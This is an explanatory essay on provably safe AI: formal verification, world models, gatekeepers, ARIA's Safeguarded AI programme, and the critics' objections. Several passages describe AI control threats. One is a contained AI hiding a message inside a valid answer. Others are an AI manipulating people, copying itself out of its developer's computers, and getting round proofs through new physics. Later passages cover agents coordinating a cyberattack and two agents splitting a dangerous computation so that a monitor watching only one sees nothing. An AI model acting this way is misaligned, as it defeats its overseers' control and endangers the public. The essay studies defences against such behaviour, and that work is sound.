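# Provable safety in bounded domains: does proving software, hardware and power grids safe reduce the risk from general AI?

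## Provable safety and the objections it met

Provable safety is an approach to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers try to prove mathematically, before a system acts, that it will not cause certain kinds of harm. The method comes from formal verification, which means proving that a system, as modelled, meets a written specification for every permitted input. Chip designers and the makers of some critical software have used formal verification routinely for decades. In 2023 and 2024 several researchers proposed extending it to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can take on open-ended tasks in settings their designers did not list. Critics replied that nobody can prove such things about a system operating in the open world. Advocates have since pointed to bounded settings, such as power grids, chips and verified software, where proofs look more feasible. The two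 sides still disagree about whether these narrower guarantees can lower the overall risk from AI, and much of the disagreement is about what a proof covers.

### A proof and a test

A program can find the midpoint of two whole numbers *a* and *b*, with *a* no larger than *b*, by computing (*a* + *b*)/2 and rounding down. The specification is that the result must never fall below *a* or above *b*. A tester might try 2 and 10, get 6, try a few hundred more pairs and stop. If the computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are about nine billion billion pairs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 290 years. A two-line proof covers every pair. The sum *a* + *b* lies between 2*a* and 2*b*, so half of it lies between *a* and *b*, and rounding down cannot push it below *a* because *a* is a whole number.

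The program can still go wrong even though the proof is correct, because the proof assumes ideal whole numbers and the machine's integers have a limited range. A signed 32-bit variable holds nothing larger than 2,147,483,647. If *a* and *b* are both two billion, their sum overflows and typically wraps round to a negative number, so the computed midpoint is about minus 147 million. If the model includes the machine's actual arithmetic, the proof fails, which reveals the bug.

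Developers of large AI models mostly rely on tests. They run a model on a fixed set of questions, or ask skilled users to provoke it into bad behaviour. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) objects that a clean result on a finite set of questions gives little confidence about other prompts, or about users who wrap the model in software that calls it repeatedly. Dalrymple wants a guarantee that for *every* starting condition *C* in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe course of events, given *C*, is at most some stated *p*.

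### The proposal of 2023

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research, set out the boldest version of provable safety in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They proposed that the only highly capable AI anyone deploys should consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Secure hardware would enforce the rule. A graphics chip would run no program without a valid proof, and a drone or DNA synthesiser would act only after a built-in checker had confirmed that the action complied with its rules. In their example, proof requirements would block a bioterrorism plot at the design of the virus, at the data centre running the AI, at the synthesis machine and at the drones meant to spread the virus.

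Most of this deployed software would not be neural networks, a proposal they themselves call controversial. Networks are good at learning, but their inner workings look too messy to verify. So an AI would discover an algorithm, then the same AI or another one would rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. One way to do the rewriting is through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute.

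The scheme is conceivable only because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The space of possible proofs grows exponentially with the proof's length, but the proof system Metamath has a checker of about 300 lines of Python. People can therefore let an inscrutable or even hostile AI write both the code and the proof, provided it has no influence over the checker. The argument in *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) still relied on this 300-line checker two years later.

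The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable and malicious AI may well find. They reject evidence short of proof because a clever adversary can fabricate it. Their argument applies within a formal description of the system and does not explain how to obtain a description good enough to rely on.

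### World model, specification, verifier

The following year, seventeen researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, addressed that gap in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which gave a name and a common architecture to a family of existing proposals. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

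A verifier needs a world model to check a specification such as "nobody gets hurt", which concerns the effects of a system's outputs. Without one, it can only prove which outputs follow from which inputs. In the paper's formal version, the model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Returning a set lets the modeller state that one of the distributions is correct without knowing which.

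Suppose an AI controls the heater on a tank of liquid that must never reach 50 degrees. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees in any minute with the heater on and does not rise with it off. The AI may do as it likes, except that at the start of each minute, if the tank is at 47 degrees or more, the heater must be off for that minute. A tank below 47 degrees gains at most 3 degrees in the next minute, so it stays below 50, and a tank at 47 or above gets no hotter. A tank that starts below 50 degrees therefore always stays below 50.

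A real heater might add 1.8 degrees one minute and 2.4 the next, depending on the voltage and the weather. The model doesn't predict these increases, but it allows for them, along with many that never happen. This makes it a sound overapproximation, so whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), a reply by one of the paper's contributors, defines soundness and completeness. A model is sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. The tank model is sound but incomplete. If the real heater never adds more than 2.5 degrees a minute, the tank never reaches 49.5, but no one can derive that from the model. Incompleteness hardly matters for safety. Unsoundness does, because a faulty heater that adds 5 degrees a minute will take the tank past 50 even though the proof is still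 valid.

A model can also be too cautious to be useful. If the modeller allows for a temperature rise of 60 degrees a minute, the only controller that passes is one that never turns the heater on. Much of the disagreement over guaranteed safe AI is about whether models of important systems can be cautious enough to be sound and still precise enough to prove anything useful.

"Guaranteed" also covers a range of strengths. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for a person to read, and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure qualifies at level 9, so the framework does not require a proof of zero risk. They grade world models and specifications on separate scales. On the specification scale, hand-written rules for a few tractable properties are at level 3, and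 the top level is a document that encodes everything humans might want in every context.

### The gatekeeper

The architecture puts a trusted checker, called a gatekeeper, between the AI and the world. It lets an output take effect only if it can verify a proof that the output is safe. Older proposals for "boxing" a dangerous AI mostly restricted the channels through which it could act, whereas this one, Dalrymple and colleagues write, uses formal verification of the output as the gate.

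Dalrymple's programme thesis sets out a workflow for building one. AI models held to roughly human-level ability talk with experts, read scientific papers and data, and propose changes to a mathematical model of the setting and to the safety specification. Human auditors review each change, much as programmers review each other's code. A possibly far more capable AI then searches for a proof that a given controller meets the specification. It delivers the proof as a certificate, and the controller goes into service only if a simple, formally verified checker accepts the certificate. One sample specification requires less than a one in ten thousand chance that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing.

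ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, a later revision of the same document, describes the earlier aim of building consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers of this kind.

### Models, measurements and specifications

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the fullest written case against the proposals, and Ammann quotes and answers it point by point. Dickson accepts formal verification as engineers use it now, but objects that it proves things about symbols, while the guarantees promised in the 2023 and 2024 papers are about the world.

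Dickson's main example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in February 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a verification tool called PropCheck and obtained a real guarantee, though Dickson is slightly wrong to describe it as covering the onboard software. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, the engineers ran the tool on the digital design of the lander's terrain-navigation system, where it checked every state that legal inputs could produce, which simulation could not do. Dickson's point still holds, because the proof covered only a design and not a defective transistor, the parachute or the Martian wind. The team relied on tests for the landing itself, and JPL's *Preparing to Land Perseverance* (2020) lists some of them, including parachute trials in the world's largest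 wind tunnel, hazard-avoidance tests in Death Valley and wheel drops in the laboratory. Dickson also argues that no manufacturer offers a proof that a drone cannot crash, even though such a proof would be worth a fortune.

Ammann grants that every such guarantee is about a model, but argues that a sound model is enough. Engineers can also add a runtime monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows, and hands control to a simpler backup system when they differ. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, replied in a comment on Ammann's post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. But a guarantee can depend on assumptions that are worth monitoring. Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that if the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property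 proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90% if *ε* is one in ten thousand, and about 37% if it is one in a thousand. Because the bound falls as the number of steps grows, it gives a reason to expect, as Dickson does, that real guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann thinks such guarantees would still be useful if a backup controller could always take over in time.

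Predicting how a particular tank or human body will behave requires knowing its present state as well as the correct laws of motion. Dickson doubts that anyone can measure enough of that state. On this view, predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the body in detail from data nobody can collect. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded part of this in another footnote, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. Ammann replies that exact starting values matter only for exact predictions. The proof about the tank needs only one fact about the start, that the temperature is below 50. For viruses, Ammann suggests similarly checking whether any viral protein could get the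 virus into a human cell, and rejecting everything that might, including some helpful gene therapies. Biologists would have to determine whether that check can be both sound and practical, and Ammann says the wider scheme built on it is beyond current capabilities.

Dickson's remaining objection is that deciding what to prove, and about what model, comes before finding proofs and is harder. AI is visibly improving at finding proofs, as Dickson already accepted in 2024, but if only a superintelligent AI could do the earlier part, help would arrive too late. The advocates' own paper gives the example of a specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and on countless facts about their circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable stand-in may track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once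 a capable system optimises against the stand-in, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling much as they have sped up programming, with experts auditing the result, and points out that other approaches to AI safety also require people to specify what they want.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in use is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, and accepts that it works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. Researchers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. For the tank, it includes the checker, the specification, the thermometer and the heater switch.

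### The size of the weights

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds starts with the AI model. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, which Hatfield-Dodds calls "completely intractable to reason about". Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the task, but it would make the conclusions irrelevant, for the same reason that the midpoint proof failed on a real machine.

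The advocates mostly agree, and say they never planned to do this. Ammann replies that the guarantees concern the formal world model, not the large AI system. Omohundro, commenting on the same post, accepts that methods for bounding the behaviour of simple networks are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A gatekeeper doesn't need those methods, because it checks only the large model's solution and the accompanying proof that the solution meets the specification, regardless of how the model produced them.

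Dalrymple's workflow does, however, include proofs about a neural network, the controller that is finally deployed. The plan is to derive that network from a powerful model by pruning, distillation or similar means, and to train it specifically so that a verifier can check it. The approach therefore avoids reasoning about the largest models, but takes on the separate problem of making a verifiable network that still performs well.

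Hatfield-Dodds also objects, much as Dickson does, that using a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone must then show that the model matches reality, and that the time might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong.

### What makes a domain bounded

The difficulty of a safety proof depends heavily on what must be proved, as the dispute over DNA synthesis shows. Tegmark and Omohundro had written of AI that would produce no biochemical design unless it was "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said that asking for proof that a DNA sequence is safe meant asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that they never meant a machine to work out which sequences are harmless. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser cannot make anything else. This avoids the need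 for a formal model of which sequences harm people, since no agreed model exists. Checking a sequence against the list requires only comparing strings, though securing the machine against tampering is a considerable task. The proof would not cover the board's judgement about which sequences to permit.

A bounded domain is a setting whose relevant states, inputs and dynamics someone can write down well enough to prove something about them. A heated tank qualifies if one number describes its state, only the heater acts on it, and a cautious limit on the heater is easy to state and check. It would no longer qualify if a passer-by could also heat it by lighting a fire underneath. Complex settings can qualify too. Chips have enormous numbers of states, but engineers designed them to follow written rules.

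The rules for physical systems have to come from science. Ammann thinks the approach best suits domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics. Human behaviour is a poor fit unless many people's choices average out, as they roughly do in electricity demand. On that basis, Ammann recommends electrical grids, supply chains and research processes as candidates, but gives up on proving chatbots safe because natural language is too open. This seemed inconsistent to Hatfield-Dodds, because the argument used closed domains to show that the approach was feasible but the dangers of near-future AI to show that it was important.

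## The advocates' case for bounded domains

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann deliberately pairs a general-purpose, possibly dangerous AI with a narrow job, which is the pairing Hatfield-Dodds objected to. Ammann argues that people could get useful work out of such an AI in a bounded domain without trusting it, and that securing enough of these domains would make powerful AI less dangerous elsewhere too. Ammann offers this as a reason to invest seriously in the approach, but doesn't predict that it will succeed or claim that it deals with every risk from AI.

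### The AI to be contained

Ammann aims to address a limited range of AI capability. The range starts with systems that could greatly increase the harm a rogue person or group can do, and stops short of systems that could discover new physical principles by computation alone and exploit them. An AI in this range might understand human psychology well enough to manipulate whoever talks to it. It might copy itself out of its developer's computers and spread like malware, or do the research that leads to a stronger successor. Ammann expects existing safeguards, such as capability tests and extra training against misuse, to be inadequate for such systems. In early 2025, as Ammann understood it, the leading developers had no concrete plan for this stage. They expected to have a better idea by the time it arrived, and some had promised to pause if they didn't.

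The upper limit makes sense because the guarantees depend on world models. A model of a power line covers the currents and temperatures that known physics permits. An AI that found an unknown physical effect could cause something the model rules out, and the proof would no longer apply to the real line. Below that limit, if the model is sound, extra intelligence doesn't help an AI break the guarantee, because every plan has to pass the same check and is subject to the same physics.

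Ammann wants to contain the AI rather than change its goals. This approach is close to AI control, research on getting useful work from AI systems that may be working against their operators. A contained AI might still hide a message inside a valid answer, so Ammann would ask it only for answers that are provably unique, or nearly so.

### Why some domains suit proofs

Ammann excludes systems dominated by chaotic dynamics because small uncertainties in them grow exponentially. Suppose a sensor is accurate to a hundredth of a degree and the uncertainty doubles every hour. After 12 hours, a sound model has to allow for an error of about 41 degrees either way. The model is still sound, but hardly anything useful follows from it. Frequent measurement helps only if the controller can act on each reading before the uncertainty grows too large.

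Individual human choices cause a different problem, which averaging over many households can sometimes solve. No physical law determines whether a particular household is boiling a 2-kilowatt kettle. But if each of a million households has a one in twenty chance of doing so, independently of the others, total demand averages 100 megawatts with a standard deviation of only about 0.44 megawatts. This calculation relies on independence, which fails when many households put the kettle on at half-time of a televised match, and would fail if an attacker could switch on appliances remotely.

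Good science at the right level of detail may be enough to model a bounded domain. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. The robot played well against people, but nobody had a certified bound on the approximation's error. The example is therefore much stronger evidence that simple models can be useful than that engineers can make them sound.

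Ammann's revised programme thesis for ARIA, written in May 2026, lists dozens of candidate domains. Many fit the criteria well, including water treatment, medical-device controllers and the firmware of power electronics. Robots working among people fit less well. The list also includes weather prediction, although weather is a standard example of a chaotic system. For this domain, Ammann aims for scientific models that people can audit instead of certified control, and suggests checking that the models are consistent instead of proving them correct.

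In a suitable domain, the specification can be much simpler than "cause no harm". It defines the states that the system must never enter, and people set performance goals separately. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which a checker has to predict only a step or two ahead. The checker lets the advanced AI act as long as a simple baseline controller, kept on standby, could still return the system to safety afterwards.

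Suppose the heater on the tank stays warm after it goes off and can add up to 2 more degrees. If the tank is below 45 degrees, a minute of heating leaves it below 48, and the leftover warmth can't take it to 50. At 45 or above, the checker blocks further heating and the baseline controller takes over and keeps the heater off. Nobody has to predict what the AI will do in an hour or understand how it decides. But the arrangement requires a safe state that the baseline controller can always reach. A tank has one, but a power grid can't simply be switched off, because a blackout is one of the harms the guarantee is meant to prevent.

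### Many narrow systems from one workflow

Ammann expects the process of making guaranteed systems to apply across many domains, even though each system would be narrow. The abstract of one of Ammann's talks describes Safeguarded AI as a general-purpose workflow for building domain-specific systems. The guarantee for an AI that balances a power grid would cover only that task, but its builders could use the same methods for a supply chain or a drug trial.

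Some of the work carries over from one domain to the next. A water network and a power grid could use the same proof checker, modelling language and tools for auditing specifications. Within a domain, the operator could keep the world model and specification when a better AI comes out, and put the new AI behind the same gatekeeper. Ammann expects this to spread the cost over time and so weaken the incentive to skip safety measures.

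A shared modelling language would have to cover behaviour that engineers describe with different formalisms: differential equations for continuous motion, Markov processes for random events, and others for step-by-step operations. A real grid involves several of these at once. The revised thesis proposes a single framework in which people could express and combine them all, and compares it to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, from which the SQL database language and the software around it grew.

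The rest of the work has to be redone for each domain, which needs its own experts, measurements and agreed specification. A good model of water in pipes doesn't help with modelling a power grid. The guarantees also have to fit together. For example, a grid controller's proof may assume that messages arrive within a second. If the communications network is sometimes slower, the guarantee doesn't hold at those times unless the grid model already allows for the delay. Covering many domains therefore depends on how easily people can add each one and on whether guarantees for separate systems combine into a guarantee for the whole.

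Ammann accepts that people would take far too long to write all these world models and specifications at the historical pace, so the plan depends on AI assistants. They would draft changes and produce surprising examples that expose gaps in a model. As early evidence, Ammann cites WorldCoder, a research system in which a language model writes world models as program code. Ammann also cites progress in theorem proving, where the success rate on miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Later in 2025, Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* gave the best score as 92.2%. These scores support the claim that AI can find the proofs. They are weaker evidence that AI can help people write a sound model of a messy physical system, which Dickson doubted.

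Ammann's plan also requires that the AI assistants don't corrupt the models they help to write. Full automation would let errors or deliberate deception into the trusted base, so Ammann wants narrow assistants and formal models that people can read. The revised thesis still lists this requirement as an open question. It assumes that AI can speed up the work without being trusted blindly, but says that the gain is larger if the AI is more aligned and reliable.

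### Securing critical infrastructure

Ammann argues that some narrow systems matter to everyone, so guarantees about them can address the serious risks that critics say they miss. If engineers secured power, water, transport and the computers that run them, a rogue person or AI would have fewer ways to cause large-scale harm. That could keep society stable enough to handle the arrival of more powerful AI. Ammann adds that rival companies or states could check each other's proofs without trusting each other.

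In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple points out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, which leaves them more exposed. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect such connections. This is a bounded problem because a firewall handles digital messages according to written rules, and solving it would help protect the infrastructure that relies on those connections.

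Ammann argues that proofs about software favour defenders in a way that most AI security tools don't, because a tool that finds bugs is just as useful to attackers. Verified software without exploitable bugs would end the contest between attackers and defenders over that software, whereas patching prolongs it.

Ammann's proposal for biology is more speculative. To avoid banning every sequence that fails the cell-entry check, laboratories would look for an antibody against each flagged protein, store its recipe, and refuse to synthesise only the sequences for which no antibody could work. Monitoring stations would search the environment for flagged sequences, and clinics would make the matching antibody when a sequence was found. The screening, antibodies and monitoring would all have to work, so biology is a poor test of whether the approach is feasible in domains where its requirements are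 easier to meet.

Even if the proofs are correct, the infrastructure argument works only if operators install the verified systems and attackers have no other way to cause comparable harm. The part of Ammann's case about using a powerful AI to run a single grid doesn't depend on either condition, so it could succeed even if the infrastructure argument failed.

### Omohundro's argument from the adversary

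Omohundro's argument begins with deliberate attacks. Ordinary tests estimate how often a system fails in normal use, which matters little to someone trying to make it fail. If a controller mishandles one input in a trillion and receives a million random inputs a day, it will fail about once in 2,700 years, but an attacker who works out the bad input can send it immediately. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be very good at finding such inputs, and want engineers to design for an intelligent opponent from the start.

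In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro says that Hatfield-Dodds has the implication backwards. Omohundro argues that a complex system with no proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness. He does not claim that formal verification makes safety easy.

Gödel's completeness theorem gives this claim less support than Omohundro and Tegmark suggest. The theorem concerns whether a proof exists, while engineers know only whether anyone has found one. There may also be no proof because the model is too conservative, as with the 49.5-degree limit, which couldn't be proved from the tank model. The presumption is more convincing as a rule for decisions. If a failure would be catastrophic and a strong adversary is looking for one, people should treat an unproved system as breakable. Tegmark and Omohundro come close to this version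 when they allow that infrastructure could in theory be safe without a written proof, but say that people would then have to make decisions without a guarantee.

Engineers should therefore build systems whose properties they can prove, instead of trying to verify existing ones. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will finish, but engineers choose which programs to write. If a program might search for an answer indefinitely, they can add a timer and a safe default, which makes it easy to prove that the program finishes.

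Dividing a system into parts can help even more. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a proof shrinks the search for it exponentially. If the number of candidates doubles with every symbol, a 40-symbol proof has about 1.1 trillion candidates. If the designer can divide the system so that two separate 20-symbol proofs are enough, there are about 2.1 million in all. This reduction depends on the parts interacting in simple ways, which is easier to arrange in a new design than in an old one.

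Chip makers already follow design rules meant to ensure that the physical chip behaves as the digital design requires. But in an attack called Row Hammer, an attacker repeatedly accesses certain memory locations to flip bits in nearby ones, which should be impossible in the digital model. Replacing the hardware is expensive, so Omohundro suggests that AI write software for these chips, with a proof that the software never accesses memory in the dangerous patterns.

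A security proof needs to model the attacker as well as the system. Omohundro says that if attackers can use only the intended digital channels, proofs about the software are enough. If they can reach the equipment, the proof must cover the physical device and everything a stated class of attacker could do to it, which goes beyond common practice. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, propose a small test, which is to design a mechanical lock that provably no one can pick. Designers would model both the lock and the ways of picking it, then prove that none of those ways works. Hatfield-Dodds called this a great proposal and offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail.

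### Using powerful AI and withstanding it

Ammann and Omohundro both contributed to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, and both rely on gatekeepers. But Ammann mainly wants guarantees that let people use powerful AI safely, while Omohundro wants guarantees that infrastructure can withstand it. For a power grid, Ammann's kind of proof might show that an AI's instructions to the generators will never overload a line, but this would not protect against a hacker who bypasses the AI. Omohundro's might show that the equipment accepts instructions only from the authorised control room, but this would not stop a harmful instruction from the control room's own AI.

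Ammann and Omohundro also make different assumptions about who controls the AI. Ammann's containment works when an operator chooses to put the AI behind a gatekeeper. Omohundro expects many people to run powerful AI without one, since anyone can download an open model and modify it on consumer hardware. Meta had reported more than a billion downloads of its Llama models. Omohundro argues that running a model is rarely harmful in itself and that the harm comes from what it does in the physical and social world, so the checks should be placed where it acts, in drones, DNA synthesisers, data centres and networks. This assumes that dangerous actions have to pass through something engineers can guard, which is reasonable for synthesising a virus but less so for persuading a person to do something harmful.

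An operator can benefit from containing its own AI whatever other operators do. Omohundro's approach needs much wider adoption, because an attacker can look for the system that nobody has secured. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Goldhaber and Omohundro doubt that society will pay for much of this before an AI-powered attack does serious damage. They want the designs ready by then, so their plan also depends on the first attack leaving enough time to rebuild.

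Omohundro sets no upper limit on the attacker's intelligence, because no AI can do what is provably impossible. For a physical device, though, a proof shows only that something is impossible given the physical laws and attacks included in the model. An AI that discovered new physics could therefore get round Omohundro's guarantees, and Ammann excludes such systems for this reason.

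## The critics' case that narrowing concedes the main point

Ammann and Omohundro both use what people can prove in a bounded setting to draw conclusions about the risk from general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds objects to that step in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, complaining that advocates cite closed domains to show that guarantees are feasible but cite near-future AI to show that the guarantees matter. Hatfield-Dodds knows the work well, having attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their 2024 paper.

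### The argument in steps

The comment makes this complaint in a couple of lines. With the gaps filled in, the argument might run as follows:

1. The case for investing heavily in guaranteed safe AI rests on the danger from general-purpose AI acting in the open world.
2. A guarantee reduces that danger only if it covers the setting in which the harm happens.
3. Engineers can get guarantees only in closed domains that science already describes well.
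4. General-purpose AI would do most of its harm outside those domains.
5. So the guarantees that engineers can get do little about the danger that justified the investment.

Hatfield-Dodds is more pessimistic than premise 3, and calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be useful. But critics could still make their argument if they conceded that safety proofs can work in every closed domain advocates propose.

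Ammann largely accepts that guarantees suit well-understood domains, so the dispute is about premises 2 and 4. Premise 2 is false as it stands. A lock on a pharmacy's drug cabinet prevents thefts without guaranteeing anything about thieves, and a verified power grid could prevent blackouts in the same way. A more defensible version is that a guarantee helps only to the extent that the harm must pass through what the guarantee covers. An AI has to affect the grid to black out a city, but it can talk an employee into handing over a password without affecting the grid at all. The conclusion then becomes a matter of degree, depending on how much of the danger lies outside the domains that people can secure.

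Neither side has put a number on that. One commenter on Ammann's post asked for a related number, the fraction of economically valuable work that would be covered if dangerous AI were used only for tasks where people can formally verify the answer. Nobody in the thread gave an estimate. If the fraction is small, companies will have a strong reason to run their AI without a gatekeeper.

Hatfield-Dodds adds that the claim that provable safety is important and the claim that it is feasible often come from different advocates, which weakens the charge of inconsistency. Tegmark and Omohundro called provable safety the only path to controllable AGI, while Ammann wrote that it was no panacea. Combining Tegmark and Omohundro's claim of importance with Ammann's claim of feasibility produces an argument that none of them made. Hatfield-Dodds still finds the pattern just as frustrating, and a funder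 who has to judge the field as a whole might agree. Ammann does make both claims in one post, but the first is about the danger from the AI, and the second is about the closed domain of the job people give it.

A weaker objection in the same comment is that advocates describe their approach as a complement to current practice while calling that practice irresponsible. Advocates can consistently say both if they think current safety measures are worth keeping but irresponsible to rely on alone.

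### Better security as a safety agenda

Another commenter thought part of the plan was worth saving and pointed to Ammann's passage on verified software. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that fixing software security would be great, and that AI might change the economics of software enough to make it happen, but judged that it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Hatfield-Dodds later added a clarification to the comment that security can be part of a safety agenda. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly is broadly in favour of using AI to build verified tools, but doesn't accept them as a substitute for work on AI safety.

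The replies focused on stolen model weights. One commenter imagined a developer whose AI is well aligned and powerful enough to help slow the race to superintelligence. If someone steals a copy and uses it to speed up the race, the plan fails even though the developer's alignment work succeeded. This commenter thought the leading developers were nowhere near able to stop a determined government from stealing their models. Another reply pointed out that the argument still works for people who don't expect superintelligence to be fatal, and that AI control also benefits from secure computers.

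These replies show that many safety plans depend on good security, but not that verified software would provide enough of it. An employee can still copy the weights or fall for a fake login page. Even perfect security wouldn't stop a developer from deploying a misaligned model. So the replies support Hatfield-Dodds's clarified verdict that security is one part of a safety agenda.

### Resisting attack and harming nobody else

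Proving that a program can withstand attack is different from proving that it won't damage anything else. A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, who is otherwise enthusiastic about proof-carrying code, explained the difference using only software, without the extra difficulties of physics and biology.

The programmer of a controller for two motors can prove that it never runs them in opposite directions at the same time, and that no input makes it write outside its own memory. With more effort, the programmer could prove that the controller meets a complete specification of what it does for every input. Much of its security then follows, because the proof also covers hostile inputs. The proof requires only the program's code and a model of the machine it runs on, however clever the attacker is.

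Now suppose the program can also send requests to other computers, and one of them is an old database server with a bug nobody has found. The server accepts 20 kinds of request, all of them ordinary, but one sequence of 12 requests corrupts its records. There are 20¹², or about four million billion, sequences of that length. To prove that the program never sends the harmful one, someone first has to specify which one it is, and that requires the server's code. The proof would also require the code of every other machine the program might reach.

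The programmer could forbid the program to send anything, but then it couldn't do any job that involves other machines. A list of permitted requests doesn't help, because every request in the harmful sequence is already permitted. Verifying the server would help. If the server's owner proves that no sequence of requests can corrupt its records, nobody has to prove anything about the programs that send the requests.

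Omohundro's strategy in effect replaces one hopeless proof about what an AI might do to the world with many proofs about the things the AI can reach, each of which may be feasible. But it works only for things people can redesign. Engineers can rewrite a database server so that its safety can be proved, but they can't do the same to a human cell or to someone's susceptibility to flattery, so the harder problem remains for viruses and persuasion.

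Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a related result, that AI agents (language models that can run programs and use other tools) can be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. In their example, one agent only sends a certain number to a second agent, which runs a dangerous program if it receives that number and otherwise stops. Franco and Gershenson compare this with a hacking incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The agents used the board to coordinate a cyberattack, and about 90% of those active on it took part. Franco and Gershenson also prove that there can be no list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on the list.

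This result depends on judging each agent in isolation. A stricter specification would require an agent never to run the dangerous program, whatever messages it receives. The second agent would fail this specification, and a group of agents that all met it would never run the program. People who write proofs about software usually aim for something like the stricter specification, so the result is less damaging to their proofs than it first appears.

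Another of Franco and Gershenson's results is harder to avoid. Two agents can each run a harmless program, with one passing its output to the other, and together compute what a dangerous program would. A monitor that watches only one of them has nothing to block, even if it can recognise every dangerous program.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Ammann quotes, concludes that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved" because a proof would require perfect quantification of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from ignorance rather than chance. But a safety proof doesn't need perfect probabilities. The model of the heated tank gave no probabilities for different heating rates and only ruled out rates above 3 degrees a minute. Whoever wrote it did have to know that nothing except the heater could warm the tank. An engineer can check this in a locked room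 by looking around, but nobody can check that a list of possible influences is complete in an open world, and an upper limit that leaves one out may be wrong. Dietterich's claim therefore holds in a weaker form, because a safety proof still needs a complete list of influences.

Ammann proposes listing, for each context, the states a system must not enter. This suits a power grid, but it doesn't show how to prove safety in the open world, so Ammann and Dietterich hold similar views on that question.

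### What the impossibility theorems cover

Several researchers have tried to support such doubts with theorems, most of which build on Turing's 1936 result about whether programs finish. How much each theorem matters for bounded systems depends on its definition of "safe".

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem a human can provably solve.

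In the simplest case, where the AI always gives an answer, the proof uses a program that asks the AI whether the program itself always stops. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever. If the AI answers anything else, the program stops. A safe AI can't answer yes, because the answer would then be false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the AI can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops. The AI can never give that answer itself, so it isn't an AGI under the definition. Training a new version to handle this program doesn't help, because someone can write the same kind of program for the new version.

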